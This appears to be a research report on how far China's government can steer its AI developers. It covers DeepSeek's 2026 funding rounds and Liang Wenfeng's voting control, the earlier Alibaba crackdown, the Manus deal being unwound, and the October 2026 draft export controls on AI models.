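DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed in June 2026 at about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. JD.com, NetEase and the venture firm IDG each put in 3 billion, and the national AI fund about 1 billion.

陈, summarizing a report by The Information based on two unnamed sources, describes unusual terms for investing in DeepSeek. Commercial investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages instead of buying shares directly. They received no votes and agreed not to sell for five years, but they got financial information and priority in later rounds. Liang's team also insisted on knowing the real identity of everyone behind each investing fund. Only the national AI fund bought shares directly, received votes and is exempt from the five-year lock-up.

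The fund has too few votes to give it much influence. The shareholdings below are from 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) and include the small additional stake the fund bought in a second round.

| Shareholder, 17 November 2026 | Share of DeepSeek | Who appears to control the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng in person | 25.60% | Liang |
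| Partnership for second-round investors | 17.27% | Liang |
| Partnership for first-round investors | 7.04% | Liang |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | The fund |

One company is the general partner of both investor partnerships, so it manages them and decides how they vote. Liang owns 99% of that company (刘, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, 2026). His control of Ningbo Cheng'en is less well documented, though it fits the claim in 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) that he had all the votes around the time of the first round. If he does control it, he now has about 99.6% of the votes and the state fund has 0.4%.

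Under China's Company Law, shareholders in a limited company such as DeepSeek vote in proportion to their capital unless its articles provide otherwise. Most resolutions need more than half of the votes, but changing the articles, raising or cutting the company's capital, or merging, splitting or dissolving the company needs at least two-thirds. To block a decision that needs two-thirds, a shareholder must have more than a third of the votes, about 85 times what the fund has. Even calling a special shareholders' meeting requires 10%.

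Liang would keep control of DeepSeek even if the reports about voting rights were wrong. If every outside investor could vote and all of them sided with the state fund, together they would have 24.7% of the votes, too little to block any decision, while Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en would have 75.3%. A merger with Moonshot or Alibaba would need two-thirds of the votes, so under company law nobody can merge DeepSeek without Liang's consent.

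As a shareholder in a limited company, the fund can read the minutes of shareholders' and directors' meetings and ask to inspect the account books, however small its stake. Officials could use this to find out how much DeepSeek spends on chips, though probably not what an unreleased model can do. The fund may lose part of this right if DeepSeek lists its shares, because listed companies have a different legal form, in which shareholders normally need a 3% stake to demand to see the books.

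A contract could give the fund more power than the size of its stake suggests. 虎嗅网 describes the fund's votes as a special channel for decisions about computing power. It also says the other investors have no board seats, which leaves open whether the fund has one. If the fund could veto where DeepSeek builds data centres or whose chips it buys, it would hold a real golden share. But the same article says nobody had officially confirmed the terms, and the other accounts of the deal don't mention such a channel. On what is known, the fund can vote at shareholders' meetings but has no way to decide the outcome.

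### Which fund invested, and at what price

Reports of the first round contradict each other on two points that matter for judging the state's role, its lead investor and its price.

In May 2026 several outlets reported that the Big Fund, the state's semiconductor fund, would lead DeepSeek's funding deal. TNW concluded from a Financial Times report of talks that DeepSeek was likely to become less independent. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, wrote that the Chinese government had already provided the money. A month later Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, reported that Liang himself was the largest investor. The company registry lists the national AI fund as a shareholder, but not the Big Fund.

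The national AI fund's initial 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of the Big Fund, according to Zhang, so reporters may have confused the two. Alternatively, the Big Fund may have held talks and then left the investment to its offshoot. Either way, the state supplied about 2% of the money, although in May it had looked like the lead investor.

Estimates of DeepSeek's value after the round run from about 330 billion yuan in 刘's account to 400 billion in Jiang and Chen's. Two calculations from share records give about 350 billion. In July the fund held about 0.28% and the commercial investors' partnership 8.52%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The fund paid about 980 million yuan, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026), and dividing that by its 0.28% stake gives 350 billion. The commercial investors put in about 30 billion, which is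 the round's total minus Liang's 20 billion and the fund's 1 billion, and dividing that by their 8.52% stake gives 352 billion.

The two results agree well enough to put the value at about 350 billion yuan, including the new money. The higher figure may come from treating 350 billion as the value beforehand and then adding the 50 billion raised. The calculation also suggests that the state fund paid the same price per share as everybody else, so officials don't appear to have demanded a discount for their approval or subsidized DeepSeek by overpaying.

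The episode is a fair test of reports that rest on unnamed sources. In May, the sources had the size of the round nearly right but the lead investor wrong. In June, they described a partnership for commercial investors and a direct holding for the state fund, and registry records later confirmed both. People close to a deal usually know its structure once it has closed. Before that, they may be passing on one party's hopes, and an investor already in the round gains from a rumour that the state is about to join. The same caution applies to the reports about the passports and the Huawei chips, which can't be checked against a registry. Those reports can support a claim that officials put pressure on DeepSeek, but they are weak evidence of how hard officials pressed or what would have happened if Liang had refused.

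### More state money on Liang's terms

DeepSeek began raising money again within weeks. The Information's *Deepseek* records that the company was seeking 50 billion yuan by mid-July, when its annualized revenue was approaching $500 million. Later that month DeepSeek told some investors that the deal was on hold. Fan and Li attribute the pause partly to Liang's annoyance that remarks from an investor meeting had spread online. Nothing in their report suggests that officials asked for the pause, although comments about China lagging behind and needing American chips would embarrass them too.

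The deal soon resumed. DeepSeek's side set up a new investors' partnership on 21 August, and by the end of October the company had raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 615 billion. It had doubled its target during the talks, partly because Nvidia chips were getting more expensive. The price of a server with eight B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million in four months, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), DeepSeek wanted the money mainly for computing power and was reportedly building a large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia.

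State investors supplied 27% of this round. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and the investment banks CITIC Securities and CICC took part, and the national AI fund put in another billion yuan. The increase from 2% to 27% is the obvious place to start looking for evidence of state capture.

Their share of DeepSeek is much smaller than their share of the money. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists what each of the 31 investors contributed to the new partnership. The companies above and a fund linked to the state-backed chipmaker SMIC put in about 26.5% of the money. The partnership owns 17.27% of DeepSeek, so together they own about 4.6% of the company. The national AI fund's direct stake of 0.39% brings the state's total to about 5%, and only that direct stake seems to carry votes. On these terms, China Mobile's holding of just over 1% isn't a golden share.

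Some details in 杨's account would be surprising if the state were taking over. One state investor had a rule against investing through this kind of structure and stayed out because DeepSeek didn't change it. Other investors asked for better terms and were told there was nothing to negotiate. DeepSeek turned down at least one backer that several funds wanted to bring in, and it gave participants little information about itself. These details come from unnamed people in the market, some of whom may have been disappointed. But the registry shows state-owned companies inside a partnership managed by Liang, the vehicle that commercial investors also have to use.

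By one calculation in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), Liang's own economic interest is about 67.4%, down from a reported 84.3% before outside investors came in. It could be a few points lower, since diluting the earlier figure by the new shares gives about 63.5%. The difference doesn't affect his control while he also votes the investors' shares.

### The crackdown that caught Alibaba

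Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, planned to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise about $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, gave a speech criticizing China's financial regulators. Four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed officials, that Xi had personally made the decision.

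The regulators' pride was wounded, but they also had a serious complaint. Ant arranged an enormous volume of consumer loans and left banks to carry nearly all of the risk. Still, the regulators had let the listing proceed until two days before trading, and such a sudden reversal is hard to explain without the speech.

In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for making merchants choose between its platforms and its rivals'. Alibaba had to end the practice and report on its compliance for three years. Its share price fell by about 80% between October 2020 and October 2022, though a slowing economy and fears that New York exchanges would delist Chinese companies also contributed. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, disappeared from public life for a time and gave up control of its affiliate Ant Group in 2023.

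Alibaba was the most famous target of a wider campaign. In July 2021 regulators ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed in New York, and a year later the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan. Regulators also fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for exclusive dealing, as they had Alibaba. New rules limited children to three hours of online games in a normal week. The harshest measure banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months.

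These cases are the strongest evidence that the party-state can stop something it dislikes, even when the company is rich, popular and partly foreign-owned. Officials could do this without holding shares in Alibaba because they controlled listings, licences and app stores, and because companies saw no point in fighting.

None of the measures required a company to build something difficult. The state can check that Ant has not listed its shares much more easily than it can check that a laboratory is doing its best on a project it dislikes. The campaign also did not push companies to combine. In July 2021 the market regulator blocked Tencent's plan to merge Huya and Douyu, the two largest game-streaming sites, because the merged company would have been too dominant. A leader could overrule the antitrust officials for the sake of an AI project, but both their usual practice and the law they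 enforce discourage such combinations.

Officials can be slow to learn what a company has found, even one they regulate closely. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, one of the worst software flaws in years, in open-source software that much of the internet relies on. The engineer reported it to the software's maintainers. The industry ministry had its own reporting system but heard about the flaw later, from others, and suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The penalty presumably made companies quicker to report flaws, but a flaw becomes public sooner or later, and an AI model used only inside a company may not.

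### Golden shares

Golden shares gave officials a less visible way to influence technology companies. In January 2023, the Financial Times reported that an arm of a CAC-backed investment fund had bought 1% of an Alibaba digital-media subsidiary in Guangzhou. In 2021, a state-backed investor had bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors.

A 1% owner with one director in three can't decide a board vote alone unless the articles give that director a veto. But the director sees board papers, hears about plans early and can tell colleagues what the regulator is likely to accept, which may matter more than the vote in a heavily regulated company.

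Both stakes are in subsidiaries that handle news, video and other content, which fits the CAC's long-standing concern with what people see. No golden share has been reported in the part of Alibaba that builds Qwen. A director at a video site wouldn't necessarily learn about a training run in the cloud division, so these shares are better evidence of control over media than over AI research. They also show how a small stake can be designed to give its holder influence. On the public evidence, the commercial partnerships in DeepSeek were designed to prevent such influence.

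### Alibaba's return and its AI plans

Ma sat in the front row at Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs on 17 February 2025, which Liang also attended. The market regulator had declared Alibaba's three years of corrections complete the previous August. A week after the meeting, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade.

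Alibaba had good commercial reasons for the spending it announced, so the announcement was probably not just a way to win back official favour. The company runs a huge cloud business, and demand for AI computing was growing everywhere. Officials certainly made it safer for Alibaba to spend on that scale, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, had put AI at the centre of its strategy in 2023, long before the meeting. In February 2025 he described artificial general intelligence as the company's primary goal. Government policy put more emphasis on factories, which suggests that Alibaba was not simply repeating it.

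The national AI fund started with 60 billion yuan for the entire industry, less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone promised to spend. Officials who wanted to redirect AI investment would therefore have to work mainly through private budgets like Alibaba's, by approving projects, supplying land and power, or restricting which foreign chips companies can buy.

Alibaba also invests in its competitors. It has reportedly bought stakes in Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, and has paid for some of its stakes partly in credits for its own cloud, Zhang writes. A start-up that accepts these credits has to train on Alibaba's machines, which gives Alibaba a more direct say in that start-up's computing power than the state fund seems to have at DeepSeek. Alibaba was also in talks to invest in DeepSeek in April 2026, according to The Information's *Tencent, Alibaba in Talks to Invest in DeepSeek at $20 Billion-Plus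 Valuation*, but it isn't listed among the investors in either round.

Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights. Beijing had proposed new export rules for AI a month earlier, so officials may have asked Alibaba to withhold them, but a commercial motive is more likely. Alibaba makes money when customers use a model on its cloud, and in 2025 it had already withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max while publishing smaller models. A general instruction to keep the best models closed would also have applied to Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after the rules were proposed.

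Officials decided whether Ant could list, how Alibaba could treat its merchants and when Ma could safely reappear. As far as outsiders can tell, Alibaba itself decided to build large models and chose how much to spend on them, which rivals to back and which weights to publish. Officials still influence those choices indirectly, because a company that went through the 2021 crackdown will try to guess what they want before they ask.

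### Moonshot and the wider flow of state money

State investment in DeepSeek is less significant because Moonshot has several state investors too. Cheng (2026) reports in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* that China Mobile, a Beijing city AI fund and a fund under Shanghai's Guosheng Group all became Moonshot shareholders in May 2026. Meituan's venture arm led the round, and Alibaba and Tencent were already shareholders. Private technology companies took the lead and state investors joined them, as at DeepSeek.

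The number of AI deals in China with a government-linked investor rose from fewer than 10 a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025, according to figures from the data company PitchBook cited by Lazarus. DeepSeek therefore stands out for how little it had to concede. It had Liang's 20 billion yuan, and investors were competing to invest. A start-up that needed the money more might have had to offer a state fund a board seat, which shareholder lists alone wouldn't reveal.

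Officials can also influence funding by keeping other investors out. In late April 2026, state planners told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without clearance. With fewer foreign investors, domestic ones, including the state, have more bargaining power, whether or not officials intended this.

China Mobile has now invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot. Tencent has also backed both, while building competing models. Investors often buy into several laboratories when they don't know which will win. A common shareholder could encourage rivals to cooperate, and a scenario writer might read China Mobile's investments as the start of a merger, but a state that meant to merge the two soon would have little reason to buy into them separately at ever higher prices.

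### Capture or support

The table summarizes what the two histories reveal about the state's abilities.

| Ability | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Know what developers are building | Weak evidence: leaders have met Liang, and the state fund can ask to see the accounts | Mixed: officials have a director in a media unit, but learned late of the 2021 software flaw |
| Block a release | Untested: no known model held back on official orders | Strong for business activities, as with Ant's listing; no known case for a model |
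| Allocate money, chips and people | Moderate: state money arrived on the founder's terms, and staff reportedly faced travel limits | Weak for money: the company funds its own AI plans |
| Direct research | Partial: reported pressure to train on Huawei chips, which DeepSeek gave up when it failed | No known case |
| Merge developers | No attempt; Liang has the votes to refuse in company law | No attempt; antitrust policy has opposed mergers |

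Some observers see these investments as the state gaining control of the industry. Cheng describes a "national team" consolidating around chosen companies, and quotes Wang Peng, a Beijing researcher, as saying that state investors bring computing power and data as well as capital. Zhang compares the government to a digital platform that attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with each other and makes it hard to leave. In her view, the national AI fund bought into DeepSeek to fit its models to Chinese chips, so that developers worldwide who use the models would have a reason to use the chips too.

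Jiang and Chen emphasize the founder's control instead, and the terms of both rounds support them. Beijing could have asked for real voting power when DeepSeek first took outside investment, but it came away with 0.28%. It may not have wanted more, since a fund that hopes to promote domestic chips can achieve a lot as a friendly shareholder. Officials who admired what Liang had built may also have worried that managing the company would harm it.

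The two readings concern different kinds of power, so they conflict less than they seem to. Liang's voting control protects him from other shareholders, but Ma also controlled Ant's votes, and that did not protect him from regulators. If Beijing decided that DeepSeek had to join a national project, it would more likely summon Liang than propose a shareholder resolution. Neither company's history shows whether he would agree or whether his researchers would work as well afterwards, because officials have never publicly made such a demand of an AI laboratory.

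DeepSeek's planned stock market listing will soon give officials more leverage over the company. It has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market and reportedly aims to file by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027. It will need approval from the exchange and the securities regulator, as Ant did. The commercial investors' five-year lock-up reportedly ends early if DeepSeek lists, so a delay would make Liang, Tencent, CATL and several state-owned companies wait longer for their money.

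## Controls on models, companies and people leaving China

Chinese officials have leverage over companies that want to raise money at home, because those companies need approval to list. In 2026 officials also tightened control over companies that want to sell themselves or their models abroad. The press followed this policy from private meetings to a published draft, so the coverage gives some idea of how fast Beijing acts on AI and how much of an early proposal survives.

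### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Its founders are Chinese, but the company moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) ordered Meta to unwind the purchase, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

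Manus is the clearest case so far of the party-state stopping a foreign company from buying an AI company. The buyer, Meta, was American and Manus had already left China, so officials were claiming authority over technology and people that came from China, wherever the headquarters was. But they acted after the sale, and a regulator has to act before one to keep knowledge in the country. Meta can return the shares and get its money back, but its engineers will still know what they learned from Manus in the meantime.

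Officials seem to have drawn the same conclusion. In 2026 they investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. In early June they issued broad new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. The Straits Times also carried a report that China had extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies. Such curbs could keep more knowledge in China than blocking a takeover would, but they are harder to document because officials don't have to publish them.

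A government that hoped to merge its AI developers would first have to stop the companies and their staff from leaving. The Manus order suggests that Beijing is willing to upset a large foreign investor to do that. It provides little evidence about whether people kept in the country would work well on a project they hadn't chosen.

### The talks of June and July

Three anonymous sources told Reuters that from about early June, MOFCOM led meetings with technology companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. They said Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, and NDRC officials attended. Two of them said the talks covered both open and closed models. One said officials had discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and limiting who could fund AI start-ups.

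Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos, an American model, could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. That worry is a better reason to want a Chinese equivalent and stronger defences than to keep Chinese models from foreigners. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the talks as a sign of tension between Beijing's open-source strategy, which aims to get Chinese models used everywhere, and the danger of spreading models that are good at hacking.

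At a roundtable in May, some legal experts had already suggested a way to combine the two. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and developers would keep the most sensitive frontier models private or release them only within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The proposal was the strictest anyone had publicly made for open models, but it came from scholars, and no ministry adopted it.

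The talks went on through July. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that the regulators were consulting AI and chip companies. But at the Shanghai AI conference that month, laboratory leaders told Asia Society's observers that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. Both accounts could be true, since officials might have been asking for opinions without pressing anyone, and not every laboratory was at the meetings. The laboratory leaders also had little reason to complain about the government at a public conference.

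The US government moved much faster that summer, imposing a restriction and partly withdrawing it before the Chinese ministries had published anything. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. By 8 July the government had lifted the controls on Fable, the model for the general public. Ordering one company to do something is easier than writing a rule for a whole industry, but the episode is a reason to doubt that a one-party state always acts first.

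### What the ministries proposed in October

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026) lists 40 technologies to be added, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. The catalogue does not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

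In AI, the proposed bans cover technology for generating and mutating malicious code, large models trained on China's "core data" (the most sensitive category in Chinese data law), and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Models of any size trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a licence, as would technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the restricted list also includes some types of chip design and voiceprint recognition.

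The draft is much milder than the ideas officials and scholars had discussed in the spring and summer.

| Idea, May to July | Announcement of 16 October |
|---|---|
| Restrict foreign access to the best closed models | Foreigners can still use them through apps, websites and programmable interfaces (APIs) |
| Restrict the best open models | Developers get an automatic licence to publish them |
| Keep the most sensitive frontier models private or in China | Bans depend on sensitive data or uses, without a general ban on frontier models |
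| Treat leaks and theft as national security offences | Absent |
| Limit who can fund AI start-ups | Absent, though a change to foreign control of listed technology must be registered |

The exemption for apps and APIs is the largest concession. A foreign company, or a foreign intelligence agency with a plausible customer account, can keep using a restricted model as long as the weights stay on the developer's machines. MOFCOM said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so it treats letting foreigners query a model as selling a service. This approach protects developers' secrets fairly well but does little to prevent misuse, the danger officials cited when defending the rules.

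### One model through the three tests

A large model trained without sensitive data would need an export licence if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it had more than 2 trillion parameters, or its capability was among the top ten in the world. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, listed these thresholds in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 120 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% of that capacity goes to useful work. The run takes 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The finished model has 2.4 trillion parameters and places fourteenth in whichever ranking officials use.

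| Test | Threshold | Imaginary model | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| Size | More than 2 trillion parameters | 2.4 trillion | Yes |
| Capability | Global top ten | 14th | No |

The model needs a licence only because of its size. With 1.9 trillion parameters and the same performance, it would have fallen outside all three tests. But if training had continued for a few more weeks on the same chips, it would have crossed the compute threshold on about day 145, whatever its size.

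Size is a crude measure because many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each word they produce, but it is easy to check. Compute is also easy to check if the company keeps honest records. The capability test is closer to what officials presumably care about, but it is much vaguer. The result could depend on which benchmarks they choose, and on whether five versions of one American model take up five of the ten places. Oddly, the test would also cover fewer Chinese models the further China fell behind, so it would be strictest when China was doing well.

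What the developer does with the model matters more than the tests. These are the main options under MOFCOM's explanation, which Xinhua reported on the day of the announcement:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the export rules |
| Runs a light version on users' own devices | Outside the export rules |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence, almost immediate |
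| Runs it abroad on the company's own cloud | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |

Giving the weights to everyone is easier than installing the model for one known customer. This makes no sense as a way of limiting dangerous capabilities, but it makes more sense as industrial policy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts over 100,000 models that other developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and argues that wide use brings improvements that lead to still wider use. A strict rule on open weights would put that cycle at risk, while a licence for private installations has little effect on it.

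Officials normally grant an automatic licence to anyone who files a proper application, but the requirement gives them an opportunity to begin refusing. The licence is available only for restricted technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can't export banned technology at all. If officials decided that a general-purpose model was good enough at writing malicious code to fall under that ban, its developer could lose the right to publish it. The item seems aimed at specialized hacking tools, but strong coding models can do some of the same work, and officials would decide which models it covers.

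### Registration, already in force

The bans and licences were still proposals in early December, but one interim requirement took effect the day it was announced. Until the final catalogue is in force, a company must complete an export registration with MOFCOM before exporting any listed technology. This includes exports already under way, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

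A company has to register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control along with the technology. The third condition covers cases like Manus and would give officials notice before the sale. MOFCOM can add other cases by issuing a notice.

The form mainly asks who is exporting the technology, who is receiving it, which country it is going to, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. These questions suit a contract with a factory in Vietnam, but they are a poor fit for an open-weight release, which anyone with an internet connection can download for free. The main items don't include training compute, which a company has to know to tell whether its model is on the list. The announcement sets no waiting period and doesn't describe how officials would refuse a registration. On paper, a company may go ahead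 once it has informed them.

Officials would learn about a model only when its developer was ready to send it abroad. The compute threshold for registration is ten times the EU's, and a model kept in China would not have to be registered even if it exceeded that threshold. Like the domestic rules, registration would therefore not cover models used only in-house.

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration formalities and then carried out their open-source releases and overseas licensing. Its Chinese post doesn't mention officials examining the models or granting permission, although AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the registration as state approval.

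Six days would have been very little time for a serious examination, given that the domestic model filing takes months. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration also covered "some recently released and forthcoming models". Officials therefore heard about some models before the public did, which is modest evidence that they can know what developers are building. But if MiniMax could register unreleased models, officials can't have based their decision on thorough tests of the final versions.

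The statement is imperfect evidence because Yuyuan Tantian wrote its post to calm fears that China was closing off AI exports, and the example of two famous companies easily completing the new procedure served that purpose. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, notes that neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The report is probably true, since a state-media account would be foolish to invent something the companies could deny. It does not specify which DeepSeek models the registration covered or whether officials asked for any changes.

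### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro as tests of a veto

Moonshot released two sets of weights during this period, one before the announcement and one after. Officials had a chance to stop a strong open model each time.

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, while MOFCOM was still consulting companies on restricting models of this kind. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so it would have met the size test in the later draft. If officials had been seriously alarmed, they could have asked Moonshot to wait until the rules were finished. They probably didn't ask, since Moonshot needs their goodwill for a stock market listing and is unlikely to have ignored them. In October the ministries left already published models out of the catalogue, which permanently exempted K3 from the new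 rules.

Moonshot's release of K3 counts against the idea that Beijing was holding back China's best models in mid-2026. But Reuters' sources didn't name Moonshot among the companies at the meetings, and officials may have thought that releasing K3 would benefit China more than withholding it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro should be a better test, because Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 19 days after registration became compulsory. If the model is on the list, Moonshot had to register it before publishing the weights. It probably is on the list if it is about as large as K3, though its rank among the world's models is less certain. Registration had taken DeepSeek and MiniMax less than a week, so Moonshot had enough time.

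It isn't publicly known whether Moonshot registered. Yuyuan Tantian's post named only DeepSeek and MiniMax, and it came out a day before K3.1 Pro launched and almost two weeks before the weights appeared. The best guess is that Moonshot registered quietly, because it would be odd to skip a quick, free procedure that its rivals had just completed, with state media watching. Or it may have decided that the model fell below all three tests.

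Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users 12 days before it released the weights, but this delay doesn't show that the company was waiting for official clearance. K3 was also in use before its weights came out, as the British and American tests of it show, and the export rules didn't exist then. Developers often stagger their releases for commercial or technical reasons.

Even a confirmed registration would show only that Moonshot obeyed a reporting rule. If Moonshot did not register and officials did nothing, the rule would look weak. Evidence of a working veto would have to include a model that a company wanted to publish and officials stopped, and neither Kimi release is such a case.

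### A veto or a softened rule

The case for a working veto rests mostly on powers officials hold in reserve. They can widen the list and add new registration cases by notice, and they can interpret terms such as "global top ten" and "malicious code generation" as they like. The Manus order suggests they will act against a deal even after it has closed. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, argues that when a Chinese laboratory builds a model as dangerous as Mythos, Beijing will need to add little to its existing rules to control it. That is plausible for a domestic chatbot service but less convincing for open weights, where the domestic rules are unclear and the export draft grants automatic licences.

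The evidence that companies softened the rule is more direct. In MOFCOM's Q&A, which appears in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the spokesperson says the ministries listened to the main companies beforehand. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, the lawyers who took part, say several AI items changed after the first draft and the published text reflects many of the companies' concerns. The exemptions also closely fit the industry's business models, since Alibaba can sell access to its cloud and DeepSeek can publish its weights.

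But the first draft isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the text changed. The lawyers' version of events was published by a state-media account, whose editors had good reason to present the process as reasonable. The leadership also wanted some of these exemptions for its own purposes. Xi had promoted open source at the Shanghai conference in July, so MOFCOM didn't need Alibaba to explain the value of open source. The companies probably improved the details of a policy that already broadly suited them.

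On balance, the October draft looks like a way for officials to monitor technology leaving the country while keeping the option to block it later. Yuyuan Tantian similarly describes registration as a way to find out in advance what companies want to export. Officials lacked that information in the Manus case. With a record of who exports what, they could later decide which exports were worth licensing rather than just registering.

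The timetable also suggests that officials didn't see this as an emergency. They began drafting in the first half of the year and published on 16 October, at least three and a half months later. Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. If they take 90 days, as the CAC did to finalise its draft rules on generative AI, the catalogue will arrive in mid-January 2027. That is quick compared with most legislatures but slow compared with *AI 2027*, in which companies start sharing ideas as soon as the General Secretary gives the order. But MOFCOM imposed registration overnight and two leading developers complied within a week, so Beijing can evidently get fast cooperation from companies when a request puts almost no burden on them.

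*Plan A* would demand much more of Beijing, because it advises against publishing the weights of the most advanced models. The ministries could quite easily change the law to replace the automatic licence for open release with an ordinary one, which they could then refuse. The companies would find that much harder to accept than a registration form, since several of them became known abroad through their open weights. Officials haven't yet asked them to stop publishing weights.

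## Whether Beijing could pool the country's computing power

The export rules concern technology leaving China. A national project like the one in *AI 2027* would require the state to move computing power within the country until one zone held at least 40% of the national total. Whether Beijing could do that depends on how many chips China has, who holds them and how well they would work together.

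### How much compute China has

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), usually by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* appeared in spring 2026 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It estimates that all the chips Chinese companies can use add up to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

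| Source of the chips | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' published revenue |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Indictments and press reports, fed into a simulation |
| Chinese chipmakers, mainly Huawei | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and shipment estimates |
| Data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known projects, plus an allowance for unknown ones |

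The bottom row is the least reliable, and the smuggling figure isn't much better. Zakaria raised his estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single American indictment. His colleague Nick Corvino worked backwards from the chips that Chinese models would need for training and serving users, and also got about 2.8 million. The two didn't compare their work until they had finished, but ChinaTalk concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

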